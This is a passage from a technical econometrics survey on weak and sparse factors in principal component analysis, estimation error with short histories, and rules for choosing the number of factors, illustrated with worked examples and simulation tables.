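Some factors affect only part of the economy. An oil supply shock may affect industrial production in only some sectors, and a factor related to company size may move portfolios sorted by size but not those sorted by past returns. Wei and Zhang (2024) study this sparse case in *Can Principal Component Analysis Preserve the Sparsity in Factor Loadings?*, where about N^α series have loadings well away from zero and the rest have loadings of zero. A factor can also be weak if every series responds to it only a little. If all loadings shrink like N^(−τ), the strength is α = 1 − 2τ, so loadings that shrink like N^(−1/4) give α = 0.5.

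Rotation can make it hard to tell which series in a sparse panel respond to which factor, because mixing a sparse column of loadings with a full one produces another full one. Wei and Zhang show that PCA mixes the columns unequally. To make the estimated columns orthogonal, it adds to the weaker factor's column a multiple of the stronger one's, of order N^(α₂−α₁), where α₁ and α₂ are the strengths of the stronger and weaker factors. With 120 series and strengths of 1 and 0.5, that is about 0.09. The weaker factor's column therefore stays nearly sparse, while the stronger factor's column may take on a substantial amount of the weaker one's.

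Wei and Zhang's simulations had three correlated factors with strengths of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6, and idiosyncratic terms with heavy tails. In a panel of 100 series, the factors affected 63, 31 and 15 series. With 100 dates, the principal components explained 92 per cent of the variation in the true factors, compared with 90 to 91 per cent for three versions of Uematsu and Yamagata's penalised estimator. With 400 series and 400 dates, the principal components explained 98 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours principal components because the penalised estimator assumes uncorrelated factors. When Wei and Zhang made the factors uncorrelated, the penalised estimator came much closer to principal components in accuracy and sometimes did better. The percentages are also for all three factors together, so the error for the weakest could be larger.

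Identifying the affected series was much harder. In the panels of 100 series and 100 dates, a rule that selected only series with large estimated loadings found 49 per cent of those that responded to the weakest factor, and 45 per cent of the series it selected did not respond to that factor. For the strongest factor, the rule found 81 per cent, and 21 per cent of its selections were wrong. An estimated weak factor can thus be good enough for forecasting even when its large loadings are a poor guide to its economic meaning.

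A factor can also be weak because only a few series respond to it with a delay. Gersing, Barigozzi and colleagues (2026), in *The Canonical Decomposition of Factor Models*, consider a dynamic factor fₜ whose current value affects all series but whose previous value affects only a few. Treated as a second static factor, the lag has only a few non-zero loadings, however many series the panel includes. If fₜ has unit variance and carries over a fraction a of its value each month, the best linear prediction of fₜ₋₁ from fₜ is afₜ. The remainder, fₜ₋₁ − afₜ, is a factor with α = 0.

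They simulated such a panel with a = 0.8, in which the first ten series responded only to the previous month's value. For these series,

fₜ₋₁ = 0.8fₜ + (fₜ₋₁ − 0.8fₜ),

and the two parts account for 64 and 36 per cent of the common variance. Ordinary PCA did not recover the common component of the first series as the panel grew, whether it used one, two, three, five or nine components. Dynamic PCA, which weights past and future values of the series as well as current ones, did.

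This failure need not ruin a forecast, because the missing variable is last month's value of the strong factor, which ordinary PCA recovers from last month's data. A diffusion index regression can therefore use it by including one lag of the estimated factor. Dynamic PCA in its original form is awkward for forecasting because it needs future values, so its estimates are consistent only in the middle of the sample. A later version uses only current and past data.

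Lags of the estimated factors do not help when there is no strong static factor. In an extreme example from Gersing and colleagues, the first series equals this month's shock, the second equals last month's, the third equals the shock from the month before that, and so on. No two series are correlated at the same date, so PCA has no common factor to extract, even though each series perfectly predicts the next one a month ahead.

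### Evidence from macroeconomic and financial data

If the factors are strong, the gap between the last factor's eigenvalue and the next one should widen as N grows. Onatski looked for such a gap in 148 of the macroeconomic series that Stock and Watson used in 2002. None of the first 20 eigenvalues was as much as 1.75 times the next. He concluded that the weakest factor was comparable to the strongest idiosyncratic influence, and that it was questionable whether strong-factor theory is useful for such data.

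The ratios of adjacent eigenvalues are good evidence against a clean division between a few strong factors and the rest. They are less informative about the leading factors, since the first eigenvalue could be 16 times the sixth even if every ratio were just below 1.75. Correlated idiosyncratic terms can also hide a gap between eigenvalues that would otherwise be visible.

A more direct approach is to estimate α by counting the series whose loadings are clearly not zero. If there are D of these among N series, the estimate is ln D/ln N, which gives 0.5 for 11 series out of 120. Natalia Bailey, George Kapetanios and Hashem Pesaran used this method in 2021, with a correction for testing many loadings at once. They found that only the market factor, out of 146 factors proposed in the finance literature, was strong for the shares in the S&P 500. They found only factors of intermediate strength,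 with α between 1/2 and 1, in an updated version of Stock and Watson's macroeconomic data. Uematsu and Yamagata likewise found one nearly strong factor in S&P 500 returns, followed by weaker ones.

These estimates depend on conventions. Wei and Zhang suggest calling a factor strong if its estimated strength is above 0.95 and weak if it is below 0.90. With 120 series, those limits correspond to about 94 and 74 series, so the label can depend on whether 20 borderline loadings are counted. In their simulations, the count also overstated the strength of the weakest factors because estimated loadings partly reflect the other factors. The count also ignores the size of the loadings, so it would miss a factor that is weak because every series responds to it only slightly.

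Gersing and colleagues measured what ordinary PCA leaves out by subtracting the PCA common component from the dynamic common component. In a panel of monthly US data, the difference explained roughly 10 per cent of the variance of the unemployment rate and of consumer price inflation, but less than 2 per cent for industrial production. They conclude that weak factors are "everywhere", where "weak" means α = 0; they call a factor with α = 0.5 pervasive. The percentages measure explained variance, not gains in forecast accuracy, and may partly reflect estimation error because both components are estimated. Even so, PCA leaves out more of the variation in unemployment and inflation, two of the series forecasters most often want to predict, than in industrial production.

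### Judging strength in one panel

The evidence does not support the assumption that every useful factor is strong, but it does not show that PCA fails. Most of the estimated strengths lie between 1/2 and 1, where Bai and Ng's results justify both the PCA estimates and their standard errors in a large enough panel.

Wei and Zhang also give an economic argument, taken from Freyaldenhoven, for neglecting factors with strength α below 1/2. Suppose a factor moves N^α series by one unit each. It then moves the average of all N series by N^(α−1), while independent idiosyncratic terms give that average a standard deviation of about N^(−1/2). If α is below 1/2, the factor affects the average less than idiosyncratic noise does. The argument applies to aggregates such as total output or a diversified portfolio, but not to forecasts of one of the few series that respond to the factor.

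α describes how a panel would grow, so d and gamma are more informative for a forecaster with only one panel. For example, suppose a panel has 120 standardised series over 480 months, with independent idiosyncratic terms of variance 0.6. By Onatski's formula, the squared correlation between an estimated factor and the true one is 0.9 if the factor accounts for 4.6 per cent of the panel's total variance and 0.5 if it accounts for 0.7 per cent. The correlation falls to zero at 0.25 per cent.

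A factor needs to be larger to appear among the leading components when idiosyncratic terms are correlated. If ten of the series have idiosyncratic terms with a correlation of 0.5, their shared noise has a population eigenvalue of 3.3, and a separate factor must account for more than about 2.3 per cent of the panel's variance to rank above it. A forecaster who keeps only the components ranked above this shared noise will discard a smaller factor, even though it may still be present in the data.

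## What can be learned when the history is short?

Companies enter and leave the stock market, and volatility changes, so someone studying 3,000 shares may trust only the last 36 months of returns. Gamma is then about 83. A limit in which T stays fixed and N grows suits such a panel. In this limit the estimated factors become exact up to rotation, but the loadings do not, because each share's loading is still estimated from only 36 months, however many shares are added.

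### A constant on the diagonal

The idiosyncratic returns of N shares in one month form a list of N numbers. If the returns are independent with variance σ², the squared length of the list is close to Nσ², and the lists for two months are almost at right angles. With 3,000 shares, the correlation between two lists has a standard deviation of 0.018, so the angle between them is usually within about two degrees of 90.

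Connor and Korajczyk's method works because, as N grows, the noise only adds σ² to each diagonal entry of the T × T matrix XX′/N, which shifts the eigenvalues but doesn't change the eigenvectors.

Suppose there are three months, one factor with values 2, 1 and −2, loadings with a mean square of 1, and σ² = 3. The factor part of the matrix has rows (4, 2, −4), (2, 1, −2) and (−4, −2, 4), with eigenvalues 9, 0 and 0. Adding σ² to the diagonal raises them to 12, 3 and 3. The leading eigenvector is still proportional to the factor, (2, 1, −2).

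PCA estimates the loadings by combining the three months' returns with this unit-length eigenvector, w, as weights:

v̂ = X′w/√(12N).

The factor part of X′w is proportional to the true loadings. The noise part has a squared length of about 3N and is nearly at right angles to them. The noise therefore accounts for 3/12 of the squared length of v̂, so v̂ is 30 degrees from the true direction. Once N is large, adding more shares does not reduce this angle.

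### Two sources of error

With several factors, the estimated directions can also be wrong in another way. Bernstein, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Principal component error in high-dimensional factor models*, separate the two errors. Let mⱼ be the variance of the jth common component over the T months, averaged across shares, and let Sⱼ = Tmⱼ/σ² be its signal-to-noise ratio. As N grows, the squared sine of the angle between the jth estimated direction and the true one tends to

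1/(1 + Sⱼ) + [Sⱼ/(1 + Sⱼ)] sin²φⱼ.

The term 1/(1 + Sⱼ) is the out-of-subspace error, which arises because idiosyncratic noise pushes the estimate out of the space that the true loadings span. The angle φⱼ is a rotation within that space. It arises because the factors' variances and covariances over T months differ from their population values, and PCA would make the same error without noise.

Suppose the history is 36 months long, σ² is 18, and two uncorrelated factors have population variances of 2 and 1. Each factor's loadings have a mean square of 1 and are uncorrelated with the other's. Over these 36 months, the factors happen to have variances of 1.9 and 1.1 and a covariance of 0.3. Their sample covariance matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 1, and its first eigenvector is proportional to (3, 1) instead of (1, 0). Both directions are therefore rotated by about 18 degrees, and sin²φ is 0.1.

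| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 36 × 2/18 = 4 | 36 × 1/18 = 2 |
| Out-of-subspace error | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Error from rotation | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| Total | 0.28 (32°) | 0.40 (39°) |

An analyst with these data would see eigenvalues of XX′/N near 90 and 54, followed by 34 eigenvalues near 18. The analyst can estimate σ² from the small ones. Dividing their average by each large one gives 18/90 = 0.20 and 18/54 = 0.33, the two out-of-subspace errors. Bernstein and colleagues prove that this ratio is a consistent estimate as N grows, if the analyst knows the number of factors. The ratio is also a lower bound on the total error in the limit.

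The rotation error, however, cannot be estimated from the returns. The same returns could have occurred with population variances of 1.9 and 1.1 and a covariance of 0.3, and the rotation error would then have been zero. They could also have occurred with variances of 1.1 and 1.9 and a covariance of −0.3, and the estimated first direction would then have been at right angles to the true one within the factor space. Bernstein and colleagues prove that any value of sin²φⱼ from 0 to 1 is compatible with the same data, even if the analyst also observes the factors. Adding more shares does not help, because they all respond to the same 36 factor values.

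This result is less discouraging if one assumes a model for the factors. If the monthly observations are independent and normally distributed, Anderson's formula for eigenvalues of 2 and 1 gives the rotation a standard deviation of 13.5 degrees, so a 90-degree rotation would be very unlikely. A forecaster who uses all the factors can ignore the rotation.

The out-of-subspace error can affect a forecast if the forecaster keeps old weights. In the three-month example, the estimated weights partly fit the noise of those three months, which inflates the component's values in the sample. In a new month, the same weights give values on only 75 per cent of the sample's scale (the squared cosine of 30 degrees). A regression fitted to the sample values would understate the factor's effect. Sungkyu Jung derived a correction for the scale in 2022. Extracting the factors again each month, as Stock and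 Watson did, also avoids the problem.

### When some months are noisier than others

The constant on the diagonal requires the average idiosyncratic variance to be the same in every month. Bernstein and colleagues allow persistent factors, weak correlation across shares, and heavy tails with finite fourth moments. However, they exclude shocks, common in stock markets, that make all shares more volatile in the same month.

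If the noise variances in the three-month example were 1.5, 1.5 and 6, their average would still be 3, but the leading eigenvector would have the proportions 2 : 1 : −3.3. PCA would exaggerate the factor in the turbulent third month by nearly two thirds, and adding shares would not correct this. The ratio of small to large eigenvalues would also no longer reliably estimate the out-of-subspace error. Bernstein and colleagues conjecture that the theory extends to this case with a modified estimator.

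### A simulated US stock market

Bernstein and colleagues simulated returns driven by three factors with annual volatilities of 16, 8 and 6 per cent, and gave every share an idiosyncratic volatility of 40 per cent. Loadings on the first factor had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, like market betas, and those on the other two had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. All returns were independent over time and came from t distributions with five or six degrees of freedom.

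The table shows the average error in each direction over 1,000 simulations, converted to an angle. The angles in brackets are the out-of-subspace errors that the formula gives with the true variances.

| Days | Shares | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,000 | 30° (27°) | 56° (48°) | 66° (56°) |
| 63 | 500 | 17° (16°) | 39° (32°) | 50° (40°) |
| 250 | 3,000 | 8.5° (8°) | 19° (18°) | 24° (23°) |

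With 3,000 shares, the out-of-subspace part made up 80 to 93 per cent of the total squared-sine error for every factor and every length of history. That proportion depends on the high idiosyncratic volatility, and rotation would matter more in a less noisy panel. With 500 shares, the estimate from the eigenvalues tended to be too low, particularly for the two smaller factors, so it is best treated as optimistic.

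With a year of daily data, the estimated third direction is still 24 degrees off. An investor who attributed a portfolio's returns to it would be using a factor noticeably different from the true one. The formula depends only on the number of observations and the ratio of factor to idiosyncratic variance, so 250 months would give the same accuracy as 250 days if the ratio were the same.

### How strong a factor must be

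Researchers outside economics also developed the fixed-T limit, for data such as the activity of 2,530 genes in 56 lung tissue samples. In *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context*, Jung and Marron (2009) let the leading population eigenvalue grow like N^α. With T fixed, the angle between the first sample eigenvector and the true one tends to zero if α is above 1 and to 90 degrees if α is below 1.

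Neither case is encouraging for economic panels. An eigenvalue can grow faster than N only if the average variance of the series grows without bound as the panel expands, which cannot happen in a standardised panel. When α is below 1, a fixed history is too short to recover the weaker factors. Bai and Ng could recover them only because they let T grow as well.

Strong factors have α = 1, which is on the boundary. Jung, Sen and Marron (2012), in *Boundary behavior in High Dimension, Low Sample Size asymptotics of PCA*, found that the angle then tends to a random value between 0 and 90 degrees. For one factor and normal data, the squared sine of the angle is 1/(1 + S), where S is the ratio of factor to noise variance per series times a chi-squared variable with T degrees of freedom. With 36 months and a ratio of 1/9, S averages 4, which gives an angle of 27 degrees, and the angle lies between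 23 and 32 degrees nine times in ten. The angle is larger if the factor moved little during those months.

Their result for several factors already contains the structure of the 2026 decomposition, as Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge. The later paper adds the distinction between what one can and cannot learn from the data, and allows for factors that are persistent or whose volatility changes.

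### When T grows more slowly than N

The quantity N/(Tℓ) connects the fixed-T and proportional limits, where ℓ is again the leading population eigenvalue and the noise variance is 1. According to *A General Framework For Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* (2012), the first sample eigenvector is consistent if this quantity tends to zero, and approaches a right angle to the true one if it tends to infinity. In *Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions*, Shen and colleagues (2013) studied the case where it tends to a positive constant. The sample eigenvector then converges to a cone of fixed angle around the true one, but its position on the cone is random.

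Fan and Wang (2015), in *Asymptotics of Empirical Eigen-structure for Ultra-high Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, derived the limiting distributions. They let T grow and allow N/T to grow without bound, as long as N/(Tℓ) stays bounded. The squared cosine of the angle tends to

1/[1 + N/(Tℓ)],

and the ratio of the sample eigenvalue to ℓ tends to 1 + N/(Tℓ). For N = 10,000, T = 100 and ℓ = 100, the angle is 45 degrees and the sample eigenvalue is about twice the true one. The proportional-limit formula, with gamma equal to 100, gives an angle of 45.4 degrees. The two formulas agree whenever ℓ is large.

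For a strong factor, N/(Tℓ) is again about 1/(cT) however fast N grows, where c is the average squared loading. The rotation also shrinks as T grows, and Fan and Wang find that it has the same form as in Anderson's theory. Their proofs require independent observations with tails about as thin as the normal distribution's. This condition is stricter than the one Bernstein and colleagues need, and it is doubtful for share returns.

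### Pulling the eigenvector towards a target

Fan and Wang corrected the eigenvalues but called correcting the eigenvectors "almost impossible", because the noise moves them in a random direction. In *The Dispersion Bias*, Goldberg, Papanicolaou and Shkolnik (2017) showed that a partial correction is possible for share returns. Most shares rise when the market rises, so the true market loadings lie fairly close to a vector of equal weights. In a wide panel, the noise is nearly at right angles to both the true loadings and the equal-weight vector, so it always moves the estimate further from equal weights. The estimated loadings are therefore too dispersed, and moving them towards their average reduces the error.

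The correction has the same form as one that Willard James and Charles Stein proposed in 1961 for estimating several means at once. Goldberg and Kercheval (2023), in *James–Stein for the leading eigenvector*, set out the parallel with baseball. Early in a season, the highest batting averages are probably too high and the lowest too low, so moving them all towards the overall average reduces the total squared error. For an eigenvector,

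corrected weight = average weight + k × (estimated weight − average weight),

k = 1 − sin²θ/sin²a.

Here θ is the error angle estimated from the ratio of small to large eigenvalues, and a is the angle between the estimated eigenvector and the equal-weight vector. A single-factor model has no rotation error, so the eigenvalues determine θ completely. The correction finds the combination of the estimated eigenvector and the equal-weight vector that is closest to the true loadings.

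Goldberg and Kercheval simulated 40 observations of 500 shares, with factor volatility of 16 per cent and idiosyncratic volatility of 60 per cent. The fixed-T formula gives an error of about 31 degrees before correction.

| Angle between true loadings and equal weights | Median reduction in error | Samples improved |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 21° | 98% |
| 45° | 3.8° | 100% |
| 80° | 0.1° | 87% |

The gain depends almost entirely on how good the target is, but even a small change in angle can matter to an investor seeking the lowest-variance portfolio. Such a portfolio offsets shares with high loadings against shares with low ones. If the estimated loadings are too dispersed, a small offset appears to remove all the market risk, but some remains.

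In another simulation, Goldberg and Kercheval used 252 days and loadings with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The limiting formulas imply that the correction reduces the eigenvector's error only from 11.9 to 11.0 degrees. But it makes the market volatility of the minimum-variance portfolio tend to zero as the number of shares grows, instead of remaining at about 2.9 per cent a year. In simulated portfolios of 500 shares, correcting the eigenvector substantially improved both the portfolios and the forecasts of their risk, whereas correcting only the leading eigenvalue made almost no difference.

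The proofs cover one factor with equal idiosyncratic variances, though simulations with several factors gave similar results. Other targets are possible. If an analyst could sort the shares into about √N groups by their true loadings, using one target per group would recover the eigenvector exactly in the limit. Analysts rarely know that much, but they do know each company's sector. *Cleaning correlation matrices with external information* (2026) goes further by forcing several leading eigenvectors to lie entirely in the space of such group portfolios. This removes more noise, but also any true differences in loadings within a group.

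Macroeconomic forecasters have less to gain. Output and unemployment load on the business cycle with opposite signs, so equal weights are a poor target unless the forecaster first reverses the signs of some series. A diffusion index forecast also depends on the factors rather than the loadings, and PCA already recovers the factors well from a short history when the panel is wide and the noise is steady.

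## How many factors should be kept?

Most of the results so far assume the number of factors is known. In practice, a forecaster has to infer it from the sample eigenvalues, and the rules for doing so give different numbers when a factor is weak.

An invented panel has 100 series and 100 dates, with independent idiosyncratic terms of variance 1. Its three uncorrelated factors have summed squared loadings, d, of 30, 10 and 2.5. If μₖ is the kth largest eigenvalue of X′X/T, the proportional-limit formulas put the factor eigenvalues μ₁ to μ₃ at about 32.0, 12.1 and 4.9. The largest noise eigenvalues, μ₄ to μ₈, are about 3.8, 3.6, 3.4, 3.2 and 3.1. All three factors are above the detection threshold of d = 1. The estimate of the weakest factor has a squared correlation of 0.6 with the true factor, so the estimate is noisy but contains real signal.

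### Scree plots and parallel analysis

The oldest method is the scree plot, which *Simpler Proofs for Approximate Factor Models of Large Dimensions* (2020) traces to Raymond Cattell in 1966. The analyst plots the eigenvalues in order and stops where the slope flattens. In the example, the successive drops are 19.9, 7.2, 1.1 and 0.2, so one reader might stop after two factors and another after three. If all factors are strong, the gap after the last one widens as N grows and the ambiguity disappears.

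In 1965, the psychologist John Horn proposed parallel analysis, which replaces visual judgment with a simulation. It generates many panels of pure noise with the same N and T as the data. It keeps component k as long as the kth eigenvalue of the data exceeds a benchmark for the kth eigenvalue of the noise, usually the average or 95th percentile across the simulated panels. A noise benchmark is necessary because of how eigenvalues behave in the proportional limit. The older practice of keeping every component with above-average variance would retain about 30 components here.

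Analysts normally apply parallel analysis to standardised data. If every series in the example has the same variance, 1.425, standardising turns the leading roots into 22.5, 8.5, 3.4 and 2.7. The corresponding noise roots average about 3.8, 3.6, 3.4 and 3.3. The third root, which belongs to the weakest factor, therefore only matches the noise average and falls below the 95th percentile. Before standardising, this root was 4.9, well above the 4.1 that noise of variance 1 exceeds only 5% of the time. The comparison misses the factor because the two larger factors raise the total variance by which standardising divides. Removing their components and repeating the comparison on the residuals would detect it.

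### A penalty for each factor

Bai and Ng treat the question as one of model selection. Let V(k) be the average squared residual after fitting k factors, which equals the sum of the remaining eigenvalues divided by N. One of their criteria, IC₂, picks the k that minimises

ln V(k) + k · [(N + T)/(NT)] · ln min(N, T).

In the example, IC₂ adds a penalty of 0.02 × ln 100 = 0.092 for each factor. A second factor lowers V from 1.105 to 0.984 and ln V by 0.116, which is more than the penalty. A third lowers V only to 0.935 and ln V by 0.051, so IC₂ selects two factors. IC₁, a variant with a penalty of 0.078, also selects two. IC₃ has a penalty of 0.046 and selects three.

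These criteria are justified in the strong-factor limit. Leaving out a strong factor raises V by an amount that doesn't vanish, so a criterion whose penalty tends to zero will eventually include the factor. A component of pure noise lowers V by an amount of order 1/min(N, T), so the penalty must shrink more slowly than that. Bai and Ng prove that under these two conditions the estimated number of factors is correct with probability tending to one. The usual Akaike information criterion (AIC), with a penalty of 2/T, fails the second condition. So does the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), with a penalty of ln T/T, when T is large relative to N. In Bai and Ng's simulations with five factors, 60 series and 100 dates, AIC and BIC both gave eight, the maximum allowed, while IC₁ and IC₂ averaged 4.99 and 4.94.

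The two conditions do not determine the size of the penalty. A penalty twice as large also satisfies them, but would leave only one factor in the example. With the original penalty, IC₂ would include the weakest factor only if its d were at least about 7, seven times the detection threshold.

### Gaps and ratios between eigenvalues

*Determining the Number of Factors from Empirical Distribution of Eigenvalues* (Onatski, 2010) uses gaps between adjacent eigenvalues to separate factors from noise. It shows that, as N and T grow together, the largest idiosyncratic eigenvalues cluster around one point while the factor eigenvalues diverge. The estimator is the largest k for which the gap between the kth and (k+1)th largest eigenvalues, μₖ − μₖ₊₁, is at least some threshold δ.

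To set δ, he uses the fact that, near the edge of the noise eigenvalues, the jth one lies below the edge by an amount roughly proportional to j^(2/3). Starting from a provisional count, he regresses the next five eigenvalues on two-thirds powers of their positions, doubles the absolute slope to get δ, and repeats until the count settles. In the example, regressing the fourth to eighth eigenvalues on the two-thirds powers of 3 to 7 gives a slope of −0.46 and a δ of 0.92. The drop after the weakest factor is 1.1, which exceeds δ, so the estimate is three. Wei and Zhang point out that the estimate is consistent as long as every factor has a strength α above zero, but that the proof requires the idiosyncratic terms to be normal, or independent either across series or over time.

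Onatski's earlier *Testing hypotheses about the number of factors in large factor models* (2009) turns the gaps into a formal test. The null hypothesis is k₀ factors and the alternative is more than k₀ but no more than k₁. The statistic is the largest value of

(μₖ − μₖ₊₁)/(μₖ₊₁ − μₖ₊₂)

for k from k₀ + 1 to k₁. The subtractions remove the unknown position of the noise edge and the division removes its unknown scale, so the critical values depend only on the Tracy-Widom law. He computes the eigenvalues from an estimate of the panel's spectral density at a chosen frequency, and the test therefore counts dynamic factors. With the ordinary eigenvalues of the example, the ratio is 5.5 at the weakest factor and 1.0 immediately after it.

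Seung Ahn and Alex Horenstein (2013) proposed two rules that need neither a penalty nor a threshold. Their eigenvalue ratio rule picks the k that maximises μₖ/μₖ₊₁. *Dynamic Factor Models* (2023) describes it as a variant of the "often decried" scree test. The growth ratio rule does the same with the logarithmic falls in V, so it maximises

ln[V(k − 1)/V(k)] / ln[V(k)/V(k + 1)].

When all factors are strong and r is the true number of factors, the eigenvalue μᵣ grows with N but μᵣ₊₁ does not, so the ratio μᵣ/μᵣ₊₁ eventually exceeds all other eigenvalue ratios. In the example, the eigenvalue ratios are 2.64, 2.47 and 1.29. The first is the largest, which gives one factor. The growth ratios are 2.19, 2.27 and 1.23. The second is the largest, which gives two factors.

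| Rule | Limit that justifies it | Factors kept in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel analysis, 95th percentile | N and T proportional | 2 |
| IC₁ and IC₂ | Strong factors | 2 |
| IC₃ | Strong factors | 3 |
| Edge distribution | N and T proportional, factor roots diverging | 3 |
| Eigenvalue ratio | Strong factors | 1 |
| Growth ratio | Strong factors | 2 |

Wei and Zhang compared several rules on their simulated panels with three factors of strength 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6. Their own rule is to keep a component if its eigenvalue, divided by N, exceeds the estimated idiosyncratic variance times √(ln ln N/N). The table gives the average number of factors kept under each rule.

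| Rule | N = T = 100 | N = 100, T = 400 | N = T = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC₁ | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| Edge distribution | 3.03 | 3.32 | 3.06 |
| Ahn and Horenstein | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wei and Zhang | 3.08 | 2.93 | 2.99 |

Ahn and Horenstein's method kept only one factor in almost every sample, even with 400 series and 400 dates, because the first factor was much larger than the others and the largest ratio came right after it. The edge-distribution estimator was close on average but erratic in the panels with 100 series and 400 dates, where its typical error was nearly one factor. These designs favour Wei and Zhang's rule, which is built for factor strengths above 1/2. In the example above, that rule would keep only two factors.

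### Counts from US macroeconomic panels

Most recent work uses FRED-MD, a monthly dataset of roughly 130 series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis maintains. Michael McCracken and Serena Ng, who compiled it, settled on eight factors. *Principal Components and Regularized Estimation of Factor Models* (2017) also reports eight from IC₂, on data from 1960 to August 2016, but only three from a version that shrinks the singular values before computing the fit. The shrinkage makes small factors explain less, so adding them no longer improves the fit enough to offset the penalty. *Robust Factor Number Specification for Large-dimensional Elliptical Factor Model* (2018) tries several criteria and concludes that four is a proper choice. *Taxonomy and Estimation of Multiple Breakpoints in High-Dimensional Factor Models* (2025), which studies how structural breaks inflate the count, obtains seven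 from IC₂.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) reports that the Bai and Ng criteria are sensitive to the maximum number of factors the analyst allows, and that they overestimate the number of factors when the maximum is 20. One possible explanation is the logarithm in the criteria. As V shrinks, removing the same amount of variance lowers ln V by more, so when there is a long run of moderate eigenvalues, each added factor can lower ln V by more than the fixed penalty for adding it. Correlated idiosyncratic terms produce such runs.

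Wei and Zhang estimated the number of factors in a quarterly counterpart with 181 series, using rolling windows of 120 quarters. Their own rule gave five factors in most windows. IC₁ gave three in the first half of the windows and sometimes more in the second half. The edge-distribution estimator mostly gave three but sometimes fell to two or one, although it is supposed to be good at finding weak factors.

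The disagreement over FRED-MD is mainly about the smaller factors. According to the 2026 study, McCracken and Ng found the first four factors stable across versions of the database and the fifth to eighth less so. The smaller components could be weak factors, lags or non-linear interactions of the larger ones, or noise, and the eigenvalues alone don't show which. A forecaster therefore has fairly good grounds for keeping three or four factors, but has to decide about the rest by other means.

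### The number that estimates the common component best

Even someone who knew the true number of factors might do better with fewer. Onatski (2014), in *Asymptotic Analysis of the Squared Estimation Error in Misspecified Factor Models*, measures the loss as the average squared error of the estimated common component over all series and dates. Keeping a weak factor removes the error from omitting it but adds the error from estimating its loadings and its values. With independent idiosyncratic terms of equal variance, the factor lowers the loss only if

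d > 1 + γ + 3γ/d.

For γ = 1 this requires d above 3. In the example, the loss is 0.146 with one factor, 0.069 with two, 0.076 with three and 0.116 with four. Keeping two factors gives the lowest loss, although there are three and all of them are detectable.

Going from three factors to four adds 0.04 to the error, whereas estimating an additional strong factor would add only 0.02. The increase is twice as large when N = T because a surplus principal component fits as much noise as possible. An earlier version of Onatski (2013) shows that AIC fails for the same reason. AIC corrects for N + T parameters per factor, but the bias from a surplus component depends on (√N + √T)², which is twice N + T when N = T.

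The factors' strengths are unknown in practice, so Onatski estimates the loss from the sample eigenvalues. He compared two and three factors in monthly excess returns on shares. Adding the third factor reduced the estimated loss for 1989 to 2000 but increased it for 2001 to 2012, which he reads as a sign that returns had become noisier relative to their factors.

### The number that forecasts best

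Onatski's loss gives every series in the panel equal weight, while a forecaster cares about one target. Suppose that in the example the target responds only to the weakest factor, which explains 25 per cent of the target's variance but less than 2 per cent of the panel's. The largest factor explains 21 per cent of the panel's variance and none of the target's. The estimate of the weakest factor is noisy, so it would explain only about 15 per cent of the target's variance, but a forecaster who kept the two factors selected by IC₂ or Onatski's loss would get none of this.

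Choosing the number by BIC in the forecasting regression addresses the target directly. The forecaster runs the regression with different numbers of components and picks the k that minimises

ln(average squared residual) + k ln T/T.

With T = 100, the penalty is 0.046 per component. In the example, the first two components do not improve the fit, and the third lowers the logarithm by 0.163. A forecaster who adds components in order keeps all three, because their total penalty of 0.138 is smaller than that reduction. One who considers every subset keeps only the third, with a penalty of 0.046, but searching over many subsets also makes it easier to include a component by chance.

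BIC is a conservative criterion for adding components. Estimating one more coefficient raises the mean squared forecast error by a fraction of roughly 1/T, so with 480 months, adding a component improves the forecast if it truly explains more than about 0.2 per cent of the remaining variance. BIC selects it only if it explains 1.3 per cent in the sample. The penalty is less strict than it looks for a twelve-month target, because neighbouring forecast errors share eleven months and 480 observations therefore contain much less information than 480 independent ones would.

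There is also little theoretical support for choosing factors this way. As Bai and Ng note, Stock and Watson proved in 1998 that a modified BIC finds the best number of factors for forecasting a single series, but the proof assumes that √N/T grows without bound. With 480 months, √N exceeds T only with more than 230,000 series. Bai and Ng add that the rule may be unsuitable outside forecasting, since it can drop a factor that affects most of the panel.

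### Keeping too many on purpose

Another response is to fix a number R that is safely large. In *Fixed-order PCA*, Liao, Tong and colleagues (2026) study the case where R is at least as large as the true number r and stays fixed as the panel grows. They prove that the surplus eigenvalues behave like those of pure noise. The surplus components are nearly orthogonal to the true factors, and no single date or series dominates them. The first R components together still contain the factor space.

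They apply this to a regression that estimates the effect of a treatment on an outcome when unobserved factors influence both. The analyst extracts R components from a panel of control variables, regresses the treatment and the outcome on them, and then regresses the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. For every fixed R ≥ r, the estimated effect is asymptotically normal at rate √T and the usual robust standard errors are valid, so the analyst does not need to know r.

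In simulations with three strong factors, 200 control variables and 400 observations, the t-statistic should have had a standard deviation of about 1. The standard deviation was 8.62 with two principal components, because the omitted factor biased the estimates. It was 1.01 with three components and 1.02 with twelve.

Keeping too few factors is less dangerous in forecasting than in a treatment regression, where an omitted factor can distort the coefficient of interest. A forecast loses only what the omitted factor would have contributed to predicting the target, which may be nothing.

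Keeping too many factors, on the other hand, does more harm than is apparent from the t-statistics. Inference is valid when the standard errors correctly reflect the precision of an estimate, even if the surplus components have lowered that precision. But the lower precision makes forecasts less accurate. The last column below gives the expected increase in the mean squared forecast error relative to a regression on the three true factors. The calculation assumes normal, independent data and treats the surplus components as irrelevant regressors.

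| T | Components R | Standard deviation of the t-statistic | Increase in mean squared forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1.09 | 3% |
| 100 | 12 | 1.12 | 10% |
| 100 | 30 | 1.28 | 40% |
| 400 | 6 | 1.01 | 1% |
| 400 | 12 | 1.02 | 2% |
| 400 | 30 | 1.05 | 7% |

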